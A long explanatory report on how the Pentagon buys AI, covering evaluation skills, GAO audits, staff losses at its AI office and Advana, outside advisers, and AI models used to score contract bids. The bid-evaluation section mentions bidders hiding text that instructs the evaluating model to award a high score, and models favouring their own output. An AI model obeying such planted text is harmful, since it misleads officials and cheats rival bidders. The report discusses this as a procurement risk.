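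Computing costs depend on where the software runs. The vendor may have achieved its 95 percent score on powerful machines in a data center, while the Army wants the detector on a small drone with limited power. To make the model fit, engineers often reduce the precision of its numbers or remove parts of it. The smaller version is in effect a different product and needs its own test. Staff of the Army's Project Linchpin, which provides shared AI infrastructure, told GAO that government buyers often count the cost of training a model but overlook the infrastructure needed to support it over time.

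Prices are hard to compare without technical knowledge. Many companies charge by use, for example by the amount of text a model reads and writes. Suppose one agent costs $2 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while another costs $3 and succeeds nine times out of ten. If failures are easy to spot and harmless, a successful result costs an average of $4 from the first and about $3.33 from the second. If an employee has to spend half an hour checking every result, the error rate matters far more than the difference in price.

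The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, chose to pay by use for its chatbot service because it did not expect most employees to use it much. Its officials also test new model versions to see whether they justify their often much higher prices. A buyer who cannot run such tests cannot tell whether a more expensive version is better.

### The skills an evaluation team needs

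Hardly anyone has all the knowledge these questions require. The Pentagon's Maven program, which uses AI to find possible targets in images, reported drawing on computer scientists, software engineers, testers, cybersecurity experts and product managers. For the detector, the work would divide roughly as follows:

| Skill | What the team needs it for | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Military use | Deciding which errors matter and which conditions are realistic | An experienced imagery analyst or drone operator |
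| Statistics and test design | Choosing the number and mix of trials | A statistician, though a contracting officer can learn the basic checks |
| Machine learning | Finding leakage, judging training data, comparing versions | Someone who has recently trained and tested models |
| Data management | Collecting, labeling and protecting the Army's own test images | A data engineer working with analysts |
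| Security | Trying to fool the system, tracing its components, limiting an agent's permissions | A practitioner with experience of attacking such systems |
| Software and computing | Checking speed, hardware, connections to other systems and running costs | A software engineer |
| Human factors | Testing how analysts respond to alerts | A specialist, perhaps part-time |
| Contracts and data rights | Turning the technical needs into enforceable terms and prices | A contracting officer and a lawyer |

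A contracting officer could learn a useful part of this in a few days. The table of hits and false alarms takes only multiplication, and the rule of dividing three by the number of trials takes a single division. Officers can also learn to ask for results under each set of conditions, insist on a test with images the vendor has not seen, and require notice before an update. They could then spot some of the weakest proposals.

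People learn to recognize that a good score came from leakage, or that a vendor's plausible explanation does not fit the data, by building models and watching them fail. A short course is much less likely to teach this. The same is true of attacking a detector or designing a test for an agent. The team also has to test the analysts and the software together, because Zick and colleagues point to research showing that people rely too much on algorithmic recommendations, sometimes just to save effort. Human factors is easy to leave out because having a person check each alert sounds like a safeguard in itself.

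One person may cover several of these skills, and others may be needed for only a few days, so a small purchase does not need eight full-time experts. But the experts must join before the Army asks companies for offers. If the solicitation does not mention hidden test images, separate results for snow or access to earlier versions, the evaluators may have no right to demand them later.

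## Where has the shortage shown up in military AI purchases?

Officials at five federal agencies, including the Defense Department, told GAO that limited access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers made AI harder to buy. The best record of this shortage is GAO's April 2026 audit of 13 AI acquisitions and 44 related contracts and agreements, awarded between September 2018 and February 2025. Four of the 13 acquisitions belonged to the Defense Department, and the rest belonged to Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration. GAO also interviewed officials at the fifth agency, the Commerce Department.

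That unanimous answer is weaker evidence than it sounds. GAO started with problems officials at most of the agencies had raised, then checked that all five agencies had them. It chose the acquisitions for variety, so they do not represent all federal AI buying, and it did not compare well-staffed offices with thinly staffed ones. The officials' specific examples are more convincing.

### Trouble with bids at two civilian agencies

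Veterans Affairs gave the clearest account of trouble with evaluating bids. Its officials told GAO that, when buying a system to help assess veterans' benefit claims, they had struggled to set effective evaluation factors, the criteria for comparing proposals, because they had too little technical expertise. Poorly chosen factors are hard to correct once the agency has asked companies for offers.

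Homeland Security officials had difficulty getting data scientists and cybersecurity experts while buying software that detects unusual activity on computer networks, so they finished some purchasing tasks late.

### The four military purchases

GAO's audit contains no equally direct account from the Defense Department. Officials on the four department programs in the audit described problems that more expertise might have prevented, but they mostly attributed those problems to other causes.

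Maven is the best documented of the four. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency runs the part of this image-analysis program that GAO examined. Agency officials said the Department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. They later found that they could not hold vendors to the weekly deliveries the program needed, because the contracts lacked clear requirements. They are now adding measures of model performance before awarding follow-on contracts.

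The officials blamed haste for this, so it can't be attributed simply to the shortage. An experienced software engineer might have insisted on a few measurable requirements at the start, but the Department's leaders might have overruled that engineer to save time.

Maven's officials also had trouble deciding which data rights they needed to keep future contracts competitive. They held a two-day meeting of lawyers, program staff and contracting staff to settle the question, but still wanted more training on intellectual property clauses for AI afterwards. This is a clearer case of missing knowledge, though much of that knowledge is legal. The program had technical experts to call on, so hiring more engineers would probably not have been enough.

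In other respects, Maven's staff bought carefully. They gave several vendors small contracts and tested their products before making larger commitments. They also studied costs over time to produce a full estimate.

Staff of the Army's Project Linchpin told GAO that the usual approach of five years of development followed by maintenance does not suit AI. They were criticizing how other government offices buy, as they were when they warned about overlooked infrastructure costs. Linchpin is partly a response to such problems and offers shared infrastructure and testing services.

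The Air Force went outside the service for technical judgement on its chatbot, NIPRGPT. It worked with the Wright Brothers Institute under a partnership intermediary agreement, an arrangement for moving technology between government and industry. It also used the agreement to buy expert help with analyzing problems and assessing what the technology could do. GAO did not report whether the Air Force lacked suitable staff or just found this route faster.

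The fourth case looks like a success for the buyer. The Army wanted AI to improve targeting on its planned XM-30 infantry combat vehicle. Proposals included license fees of about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for a fleet of roughly 1,700. The Army refused and began looking for a cheaper form of license. Rejecting that price took little technical expertise, but working out a reasonable alternative takes some understanding of what the software costs to supply and update.

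All these contracts date from before the main staff departures of 2025, so the difficulties in GAO's audit cannot be a result of those cuts and suggest an older problem. Officials at all the agencies said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI. GAO's four recommendations were about collecting and sharing lessons, and none called for more experts. GAO evidently thought that agencies could avoid some mistakes by making better use of what their buyers had already learned.

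### Departures from the Pentagon's AI office

A program office without AI specialists might turn to the CDAO. The Pentagon created it in 2022 by merging the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service, the office of the chief data officer and the Advana data program. The CDAO's head reported to the deputy secretary of defense. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, the CDAO is principally responsible for developing and deploying AI across the Department.

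Many leaders of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) left in early 2025. DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* names several, including the acting deputy for acquisitions and assurance and the director of the Defense Digital Service, who left along with her team. One unnamed official called the office "clearly in crisis", with people leaving under the administration's workforce reductions or by choice. The office did not disclose how many had taken the resignation offers. A defense official replied that many of the changes were meant to match staff to the office's functions.

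The CDAO also abolished its chief technology officer's directorate, to which the Department had allocated more than $340 million in fiscal 2024. A CDAO official said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’* that this had "minimal mission impact" because every other directorate had strong technical staff. That may be true, since engineers who work within a project team can be more useful to it than engineers in a separate unit. But the official would not say where the directorate's employees and money had gone, so outsiders cannot tell whether the CDAO kept those experts.

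In August 2025 the Pentagon placed the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael. Some officials hoped Michael would restore the lost staff, while others feared that AI tools nearly ready for use would turn into research projects. The CDAO's acting deputy, Andrew Mapes, later said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had let the office work much faster, though he would have found it hard to criticize the move in public.

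Michael himself confirmed the loss of talent in December 2025, when he said that the CDAO had once had "some great engineers", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort*. He said many of the best people had left because the office was not turning its work into usable products, and that they were very hard to replace because private companies paid AI experts so much. He had joined the Pentagon only that May, and his explanation blamed the office's earlier performance instead of the administration's cuts. His statement that good people had left is more credible than his explanation, because it was awkward for the official in charge to admit.

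The CDAO's leadership kept changing too. Its chief, Douglas Matty, moved to a missile defense project in December 2025 after about eight months in the job. In January 2026 the Pentagon replaced him with Cameron Stanley, a former Department employee who came from Amazon Web Services, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Names Cameron Stanley Next AI Chief*. Stanley was the office's fourth permanent head since 2022. The Pentagon has since renamed it the Super Intelligence Office, following a September 2026 order from President Trump that agencies call AI "super intelligence."

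### Three of ten responsible-AI posts

GAO's October 2026 report gives the only precise figure for vacancies in the CDAO. It covers posts for "Responsible AI", the Department's name for its approach to making AI systems safe, lawful and trustworthy. A 2023 memo authorized ten of these posts, including an AI ethicist, and the office had filled three by February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reports this figure. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the other posts while the office was restructuring, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an article on the AI news site Bot Mutiny.

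Officials said these employees' division was meant to build trust in AI by rigorously assessing, testing and monitoring it, while removing regulatory obstacles. The employees do not choose contractors, but vacancies in the division may leave program offices with less guidance on what to demand from a vendor. The vacancies do not prove that any office bought badly.

Some of the division's difficulties began before the 2025 cuts. The council that coordinates responsible AI across the Department stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not meet again until August 2025. CDAO officials said they had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the Department told GAO that they ran into problems during the gap that the council could have helped with. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete.

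GAO also surveyed ten parts of the Department about one AI use each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four respondents said that none of their system's requirements matched the Department's responsible-AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. Without monitoring, a program office is unlikely to notice model drift. The Air Force said that companies' proprietary models came with too little information about their data, algorithms and other characteristics. An expert could have asked for that information before the Department signed the contract, though a vendor with a popular product may refuse to provide it.

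The Department agreed to address the division's staffing needs, but it has not yet established how many AI specialists it has. GAO had earlier recommended that it set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. The Department planned to assign job codes to these employees by September 2026 and said it needed more money to finish the work. GAO still listed the recommendation as open in May 2026.

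### Advana

Advana, a platform that combines data from across the Defense Department, is the case that most directly links lost staff to a stalled military purchase. The Pentagon planned to run AI tools on Advana, though the platform is not itself an AI system. Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform*, from August 2025, gives the fullest account and relies mostly on unnamed current and former officials.

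The Department's comptroller launched Advana in 2021 to track what the Pentagon was buying and where those purchases were going. Within months, the platform had about 20,000 users in 42 organizations, and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton had a five-year, $674 million contract to expand and maintain it. American troops used Advana to coordinate munitions deliveries to Ukraine. By 2023, it had more than 72,000 users and far more data than its designers had expected.

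The system could not handle this growth. In June 2024 the CDAO, which had taken over Advana, paused development to strengthen the underlying design and improve the user interface. It decided to split the platform into one part for urgent and often classified military needs and another for slower business records. The two would stay connected so that a commander could use supply data in a war plan.

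A month later the CDAO announced a plan for a ten-year contract worth up to $15 billion, under which more software and cloud companies would work on the platform alongside Booz Allen. It invited proposals that September.

The CDAO then lost "nearly 60 percent of its workers", including supporting staff and two top architects of the system, according to Defense One. Promised upgrades slipped repeatedly, and in July 2025 the Department put the $15 billion plan on hold. Officials said some of the consequences were already visible: the platform could not meet demand, advanced analysis was difficult to run on it, and some commands had started keeping their data to themselves again.

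The 60 percent figure is ambiguous. Defense One's wording suggests that it covers the whole CDAO, but the article later refers to "the loss of a few staffers", which fits a small Advana team better. An official quoted in the article also gave a figure of about 60 percent but called it turnover, which includes people the office later replaced. The article does not give the number of employees before or after the cuts.

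Accounts also differ on what happened to the contractors. The same official said the Department had cut contract staff by 80 percent. In an April 2025 memo, the Pentagon canceled consulting contracts it considered duplicative, including at least one with Booz Allen. Two current officials said this had reduced the company's support for Advana. But another person familiar with the matter said decisions on the Advana contracts came before the memo, and that any staff reductions were normal changes between contracts. Booz Allen was still due to support the platform until early 2027.

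The Department told Defense One that claims of dysfunction were "unfounded" and that senior leaders were reviewing a recommendation on Advana's future.

Even so, the officials' explanation for the delay is believable. A private company can buy a finished data system and connect it fairly quickly, but the Pentagon has to verify the security and reliability of the software, hardware and data. Reviewing one new source of training data for an AI system can take months. Pentagon staff also have to know where the data is among hundreds of offices and commands that keep their own records. A new contractor would not know this, so the departure of a few architects could delay a very large contract. However, the platform was struggling before anyone left, and a new administration might have reconsidered a $15 billion plan anyway.

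Later events suggest that the cuts delayed the work more than they ended it. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that the CDAO was splitting the platform in two. The old Advana would continue to support financial management and audits, while a new War Data Platform would supply data for military operations and intelligence. His predecessors had chosen a similar split two years earlier. Stanley described the change as "decoupling" business functions from military needs, but did not explain whether the two platforms would stay connected as in the original plan.

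The harm in the Advana case differed from the harm at Veterans Affairs. The CDAO had too few people left who understood the system to go ahead with the purchase, and nobody has suggested that the remaining staff chose a bad product.

### What the sellers think

Bowne (2023), a lawyer serving in the US military, collected AI companies' views of the Pentagon's buyers for his doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*. He invited 370 American firms with products of possible military use to answer a survey. Executives at 111 of them completed it, and he then interviewed 15, including seven chief executives. Twelve of the 15 firms already did some business with the Pentagon.

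Many of the interviewees believed that the Department's lack of technical knowledge led it to give some contracts to the firms with the best marketing instead of the best technology. One Silicon Valley executive said the Department had trouble recognizing new ideas because it could not evaluate possible solutions. If they were right, the Department was making the mistake that the smart-buyer argument predicts.

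The interviewees had a stake in saying so. A company that has lost a competition would rather blame the judges' ignorance than its own product. Several also wanted the Department to rely less on written proposals and more on demonstrations, which suited their way of selling. Bowne did not check any award against the quality of the competing products, and he cautioned that the interviews recorded perceptions, not facts. He also selected interviewees who could contribute to his developing theory about contracts, so the number who agreed is weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

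The interviews are also old. Bowne received ethics approval in 2020 and described the interviewees in a February 2021 article. The interviewees were therefore discussing the Pentagon before it created the CDAO, and products sold before ChatGPT.

On intellectual property, though, the sellers' complaints match what government officials later told GAO. Most of Bowne's interviewees said that contracting officers typically did not understand why they needed particular rights and asked for more than they reasonably required. One executive wanted a government customer sophisticated enough to negotiate a proper license, but said, "I've never found that in the DoD." Maven's officials admitted that they were similarly unsure which rights to ask for. This is the most reliable finding in the interviews because buyers and sellers, who have opposite interests, described much the same weakness.

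Sellers may have mistaken some reasonable disagreement for ignorance. Most of Bowne's interviewees saw AI as a tool and thought it was a mistake to treat it as a service. But officials on some of the most sophisticated programs in GAO's audit said that the vendor's continuing service affected performance more than the algorithm's quality did. GAO concluded that buying AI as a service was often the better choice.

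### Rapid adoption despite the shortage

The Pentagon has kept buying AI despite the shortage. In July 2025, after many of the CDAO's leaders had left, the Department signed other transaction agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million, though it may spend much less. According to Stanley, the CDAO has cut the time it takes to award such agreements from years to as little as 45 days.

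In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its employees access to commercial AI models. By May 2026 it had more than 1.2 million users, who had deployed over 60,000 AI agents through it. The CDAO had trained more than 30,000 people to use the platform, about one for every 40 users. Another 50,000 or so people used the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built and the CDAO oversees. It combines intelligence and other data for commanders.

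Stanley told the subcommittee that Maven and the War Data Platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 operation against Iran. In his view, this settled whether military AI works, and the Department now had to expand it to more than three million users. His figures are strong evidence against any claim that the Pentagon has too few experts to put AI into use, because large numbers of people would not keep using software in a war if it were useless to them.

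Stanley's statement is weaker evidence that the Department buys well. He runs the office that supplies these systems, and he was asking Congress for significant investment. He did not say in it how often Maven identified the wrong object, how its results compared with those of a rival product, or whether the price was fair. A count of targets struck measures how much the military used the system, and fast adoption does not show that a product is good.

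The amount of expertise needed also depends on the product. A chatbot for office work is close to what companies already sell to millions of customers, and employees can often spot its worst mistakes. The Department can probably buy one competently with few specialists. Software that helps choose targets has no comparable civilian market, and its users may never learn which targets it missed. An agreement signed in 45 days leaves little time to test such a system beforehand, although the Department can still test the prototype before ordering more.

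### No public case of a failed system

No well-documented public case links a military AI system's failure to a lack of expertise in the office that bought it. Advana comes closest, but it is a data platform, and the Department suffered a delay rather than a failure. The three retired systems in GAO's sample were all civilian. Veterans Affairs dropped one, which searched survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, because it did not improve on existing methods enough to justify its cost. The Federal Emergency Management Agency retired the other two. GAO did not attribute any of the three decisions to a lack of experts.

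That absence is weaker evidence because the Pentagon's AI purchases are hard to see. In February 2026 the Department counted 378 uses of AI, and GAO's two audits examined no more than 14 of them individually. GAO had to select its four military acquisitions from a classified list, whereas it could find civilian ones in public inventories. The Department also buys much of its advanced AI through other transaction agreements, which GAO has warned can reduce transparency and accountability. If a targeting program failed because nobody in the program office understood the vendor's test, the public would probably not hear of it. But secrecy also hides good purchases, so it is no reason to assume many hidden failures.

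It has even become harder to find out who is responsible. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the CDAO's website once listed its senior officials, but by November 2026 named only Stanley and his deputy. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System. An unnamed source told Vincent that its director had left the post and that several other senior positions in the office were empty.

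Even officials with full access might not be able to say where the shortage has shown up in military AI purchases. GAO found that the Department had no requirement to record what its staff learned from AI purchases, including those it abandoned. The Department has agreed to introduce such a requirement.

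## Can outside experts, commercial markets or AI itself supply the judgement?

One argument against rebuilding an in-house AI staff is that most of the engineers who understand the newest models work for companies, which invested more than $250 billion in AI in 2024, according to Stanford figures in GAO's April 2026 audit. The government struggles to match industry pay and would need years to build a staff. An engineer who leaves a leading AI company for a program office also starts to fall behind when the next generation of models appears.

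Commercial customers also test products on a scale that no program office can match. Suppose a model that reads documents makes a certain serious error once in every 10,000 documents. An Army office that processes 1,000 documents a week would see the error about once every ten weeks. Companies that together process a million a day would see it about 100 times a day, and many would complain or switch to a rival. The Army can learn from their choices without knowing how the model works. A senior official at the General Services Administration told GAO that today's AI market resembles the search engine market of the early 2000s, and that agencies should avoid committing to the next AltaVista when another Google would probably emerge. Ordinary users picked Google, and testing by a government laboratory would have added little.

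### The commercial-first policy

Federal policy has moved toward this view. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy commercial products and services as far as practicable, and officials have since changed the main procurement rules to match. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy emphasizes rapid deployment and partnerships with industry (Lee, Barna and colleagues, *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2026).

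Supporters defend this policy in large part because it makes buying faster. Leaders at Veterans Affairs told GAO that a traditional contract could take two years to award, by which time agencies were no longer buying anything innovative. Even a careful evaluation may choose an outdated product if it takes that long.

Defenders also expect competition to discipline suppliers. In a June 2025 Defense One commentary, *SecDef wants to insource work*, a former member of the Defense Business Board called wider competition the surest way to hold contractors accountable. Bowne found that AI companies considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules, which he counted among the biggest obstacles to working with those companies. If the rules keep the best companies away, even expert evaluators can choose only from the companies that remain.

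But neither writer thought the market would be enough on its own. Bowne recommended giving the Department's staff more training in AI and commercial contracts. The Defense One commentator wanted a serious plan to rebuild the Pentagon's own talent.

Commercial success is most useful as evidence of a product's quality when commercial customers do similar work and can see the errors. It is much weaker evidence for software that finds camouflaged vehicles, which few of them need. Popularity inside the government is also a poor guide when the product is almost free. The General Services Administration has made government-wide agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at below-market prices. Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, warns in *Abdicated Judgment* that such loss-leader pricing can lead agencies to depend on one vendor, and also thinks the companies'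 standard terms give agencies too little information and control.

Buying through an existing contract can weaken the buyer's position too. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used one to meet a deadline for software that helps communities plan for disasters. Its officials told GAO that, as a result, they could not require the vendor to test the product after the award.

Even when a rule favors commercial products, an official must be able to recognize a suitable one. Percipient.ai, an AI company, sued over a contract at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, arguing that the agency had not fairly considered its platform, as federal law required. In August 2025 the full Federal Circuit appeals court ruled that the company could not bring the case because it had never submitted a proposal, according to the law firm Pillsbury. After that ruling, a company in Percipient's position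 has little chance of persuading a court to review the agency's technical judgement.

### Research centers and support contractors

The Pentagon's affiliated research centers, the FFRDCs and UARCs, are probably the closest substitute for government scientists. They are well informed because they have access to the government's plans, and fairly independent because their competition with industry is limited. They can also set pay more freely than the civil service can. A program office could ask MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to design an independent test of an image detector and reasonably trust the result.

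But the centers are costly, because the Department pays for their salaries, buildings and overhead. They also depend on its offices for work, which could make it awkward to tell an important sponsor that its favorite program will fail. A center's scientists may know radar or satellites better than anyone in industry, yet have no more experience building the largest AI models than a defense laboratory does. The centers can also answer only the questions that officials bring to them.

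Support contractors are easier to hire and can supply almost any skill. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the military's computing, had about 20,000 workers in May 2025, of whom 6,800 were civilian employees and 1,200 were in uniform. Most of the rest were contractors, according to Defense One's *Pentagon aims to save money by reducing consulting contracts*. The Army's Project Linchpin has a contract for testing and evaluation.

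Outside help can disappear quickly. In April 2025 the Pentagon canceled consulting and IT contracts worth up to $5.1 billion. In May Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required the deputy secretary's approval for most new IT consulting contracts of $10 million or more. He also told offices to use their own employees where possible, even as the Department was cutting its civilian staff. Stan Soloway, a former Pentagon acquisition official who later led a contractors' trade association, said the targeted contracts reflected "where the human-capital gaps are". He had spent years representing such companies, but his point is hard to dispute, because an office that hired a consultant for lack of an engineer has neither once the contract is canceled.

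Independence is harder for contractors than for the research centers. At White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, the Department's largest land test range, a joint venture called Southwest Range Services provides engineering support for weapons tests. When it won the work again, a losing bidder, TRAX International, objected that affiliates of one of the partners made the kind of electronic equipment the venture would help test.

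An Army contracting officer investigated by taking sworn statements from the companies, obtaining a list of everything the affiliates had delivered to the Department, and asking Army test staff whether Southwest Range had tested any of it. They found no sign that it had. In *TRAX International Corporation* (2026), GAO rejected the complaint because TRAX had not produced the "hard facts" needed to prove a conflict. The outcome favors the contractor, but the Army could check the companies' statements only because its own employees knew what happened on the range.

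The case also suggests that institutional memory can survive contracting out. Southwest Range said it had kept 97 percent of the existing workforce when it took over in December 2019, and it proposed to keep everyone under the new contract. The same engineers may stay at a site for many years while their employer changes, which preserves their knowledge of the range, although the government still has to pay a company for access to it.

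### The Commerce Department's testing center

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests commercial AI models but does not sell any. One expert team could serve the whole government, and its test of a popular model could be useful to hundreds of buyers, so program offices would not each have to repeat it.

The center's public work is relevant to defense mostly in a general way. In September 2025 it published a comparison of the performance, cost and security of American models and those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which could help the Pentagon avoid a risky model. In April 2026 GAO described the center's security evaluations with other agencies, and its methods for others to use, mainly as plans.

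In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of tests to help agencies judge a model's risks in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale made the tests in partnership with the center, which FedScoop calls by a newer abbreviation, CAISSI. Scale also sells AI services to the Defense Department, so the government still needs somebody to check the tests. NIST, the center's parent institute, opened a separate testbed in July, but its first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Bennet's *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (2026).

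None of this public work covers questions specific to a particular military purchase, such as whether a detector works in snow or whether an agent can safely use an Army supply database. More work may exist in secret. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but did not publish the document or its metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The National Security Agency has a key role in the government's voluntary testing program (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The agency is part of the Defense Department, so its involvement is a use of in-house expertise. Its work could help program offices a great deal if they are allowed to see the results.

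### Executives with part-time commissions

In June 2025 the Army created Detachment 201, also called the Executive Innovation Corps, to bring in industry's knowledge directly. It made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The Army wanted their advice on technology and hoped that other specialists would serve without giving up their careers.

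Few civil servants have comparable experience of building AI products, and the Army got it for very little money. But press reports put each person's commitment at about 120 hours a year, so the four together would supply 480 hours, less than a quarter of what one full-time employee works. That is enough time to question a strategy or recommend a good engineer, but not to read several hundred pages of competing proposals and follow the winner's work for five years.

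The appointments started an argument about conflicts of interest. Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System, and OpenAI was one of four companies that signed AI agreements with the Pentagon in mid-2025. Critics feared the executives would learn about the Army's plans before their competitors did, or steer the Army toward products like those their companies sold. The Army said the executives would not work on matters involving their employers. Defenders could add that reservists have always had civilian jobs, and that federal law already bars officers from taking part in government decisions that affect their own finances.

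Strict recusal would prevent the most obvious abuses, such as an executive helping to choose his own company. It works less well for general advice. An executive who persuades the Army to buy more commercial software may sincerely believe the advice is sound and still benefit his employer. Recusal also makes the arrangement less useful, because an executive has to stay out of many of the purchases he knows most about. Palantir's technology chief, for example, would be well qualified to assess a rival data platform but would have to recuse himself because his company competes with it.

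These comparisons are approximate, since the quality of the people matters as much as the type of organization:

| Source of advice | Knowledge of the mission | Independence from sellers | Cost | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFRDCs and UARCs | Strong in their own fields | Good, but they depend on the Department for work | High | Good, under long-term agreements |
| Support and test contractors | Often strong at one site or program | Varies, and the government has to check it | Often high, but flexible | Staff may stay for years, or leave when a contract ends |
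| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Limited | Good, though it works with AI companies | Low for each buyer | Depends on its budget and access to models |
| Detachment 201 | Limited at first | Weak on subjects close to the executives' businesses | Very low | Weak, because they serve part-time |

### AI models as evaluators

A program office with too few engineers could also use an AI model to read the proposals. The Army announced a generative AI pilot for its acquisition staff in 2024 (Albon, 2024, *US Army to launch AI pilot project for acquisition workforce*). By August 2026 it was testing Army MAX, an AI-assisted platform meant to speed up service purchases (Jamison, 2026, *Army Pilots AI-Assisted Army MAX Platform to Accelerate Service Acquisitions*).

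U.S. Special Operations Command has gone further into source selection. In one solicitation it told bidders that it might use AI to summarize their proposals, check them against the requirements and highlight "areas of potential strength, weakness, or risk". Officials would make all the final judgements. The law firm Burr & Forman, which described the solicitation in *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*, objected that strengths and weaknesses are essentially the whole basis for many awards. The command also said it would not save the tool's reports, which would make a mistake very hard to trace.

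Outsiders cannot tell how common AI bid evaluation is. By July 2026 only a handful of solicitations, all from the Defense Department, had warned bidders about it, according to Timm's *Disclosure for thee but not for me* (2026). The Department is exempt from the White House rules that require civilian agencies to disclose such uses. No federal acquisition rule specifically governs AI in bid evaluation, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). Timm represents contractors in disputes over awards, so he has an interest in more disclosure.

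The White Sands competition produced the best-known dispute. TRAX bid about $420 million and Southwest Range about $449 million. The Army decided that the technical quality of Southwest Range's proposal justified the extra $29.4 million. The Army had recorded a weakness against TRAX for planning to mirror the range's organization when it reassigned staff. TRAX replied that its proposal mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section. The Army admitted the mistake, but GAO found it harmless because the deciding official had not relied on it.

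TRAX sued in late July 2026, alleging that the weakness was a "classic AI hallucination" that nobody on the evaluation board had checked, according to Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (2026). The Army said that the deciding official had not used AI. According to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency*, TRAX complained that the Army would not say whether the evaluation board had used it. The allegation is unproven, and a human evaluator could have made the same error. Another company, Salient CRGT, alleged improper AI use in a $472 million order from a different defense agency but dropped the argument, apparently for lack of evidence.

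Current models are good enough to help with parts of an evaluation, especially well-defined technical questions whose answers a specialist can check. A model can work out whether 100 trials support a vendor's claimed failure rate, whether two sections of a proposal contradict each other, or whether the promised computing power fits on a small drone. It may well do this better than a contracting officer with no technical training, and it can check every bid in an afternoon.

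Choosing the best proposal is a different kind of task because the evaluator has to decide which facts matter. Language models also tend to favor their own output, which is a serious flaw when they are used to score bids, especially if companies use the same models to write them. A bidder could draft its proposal with the model it expects the Army to use, or hide text in the file that instructs the model to give the proposal a high score.

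The conflict gets worse if one of the bidders made the model. Suppose two AI companies compete to supply a planning assistant, and the evaluators use one company's model to compare the proposals. Because of its training, the model might rate that company's approach more highly without anyone intending it. The rival's confidential designs and prices would also pass through software that its competitor built. GAO recognizes a potential conflict when a contractor has to assess its own products or a competitor's. But a losing bidder needs hard facts to prove a conflict, and would have trouble getting them if the model was proprietary and the government had deleted its reports.

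The Army could reduce these problems by hiding the bidders' names, running several models and keeping all the results. It could also add deliberate errors to old proposals and count how many each model finds. Using a model from a company that is not bidding could help too, but one may be hard to find when most of the leading AI companies want the contract. Somebody also has to design these checks and understand the results.

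Tillipman points out that an AI tool can produce a long, detailed record that nobody in the agency can defend. She thinks such tools can help if they give readable reasons, apply the stated criteria, link each conclusion to the proposal and let officials reject what they find unconvincing. An official can ask a human evaluator about a strange score and learn how it came about. An AI model will also give an explanation when asked, but that explanation may not describe how the model reached the score.

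### Who chooses the advisers?

Federal rules let the source selection authority use other people's analysis but require the final decision to represent that official's independent judgement. Someone still has to decide whether a purchase needs a radar specialist or a statistician, whether a research center has tested the right thing, and what to do when two advisers disagree. An official who cannot follow the argument will tend to accept the more confident adviser's view, a mistake the official could also make with bidders.

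A study team led by Hans Binnendijk of the National Defense University examined the Army's plans in 2002, before Future Combat Systems, the Army program that Boeing helped to run. The team warned that the government needed enough in-house expertise to stop outside technical advice from effectively becoming the technical decision.

More disclosure from vendors would not remove that need. A bipartisan Senate bill from October 2026 would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for the Pentagon's large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The reports would be useful only if someone at the Department could judge whether a reassuring answer was sound.

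This is an argument for having some experts inside the government. The Pentagon would not have to match industry's staff or train its own large models. One experienced engineer who knows which specialists to consult might serve several program offices, while a research center does the detailed tests and an AI model checks the arithmetic.

For ordinary office software, these substitutes may be enough, and an in-house machine learning expert would add little. A contracting officer who wants a tool to transcribe meetings or draft routine letters can buy it at a price the General Services Administration has negotiated and ask a security specialist to check how it handles military data. If the tool works poorly, the officer can change vendors fairly easily.

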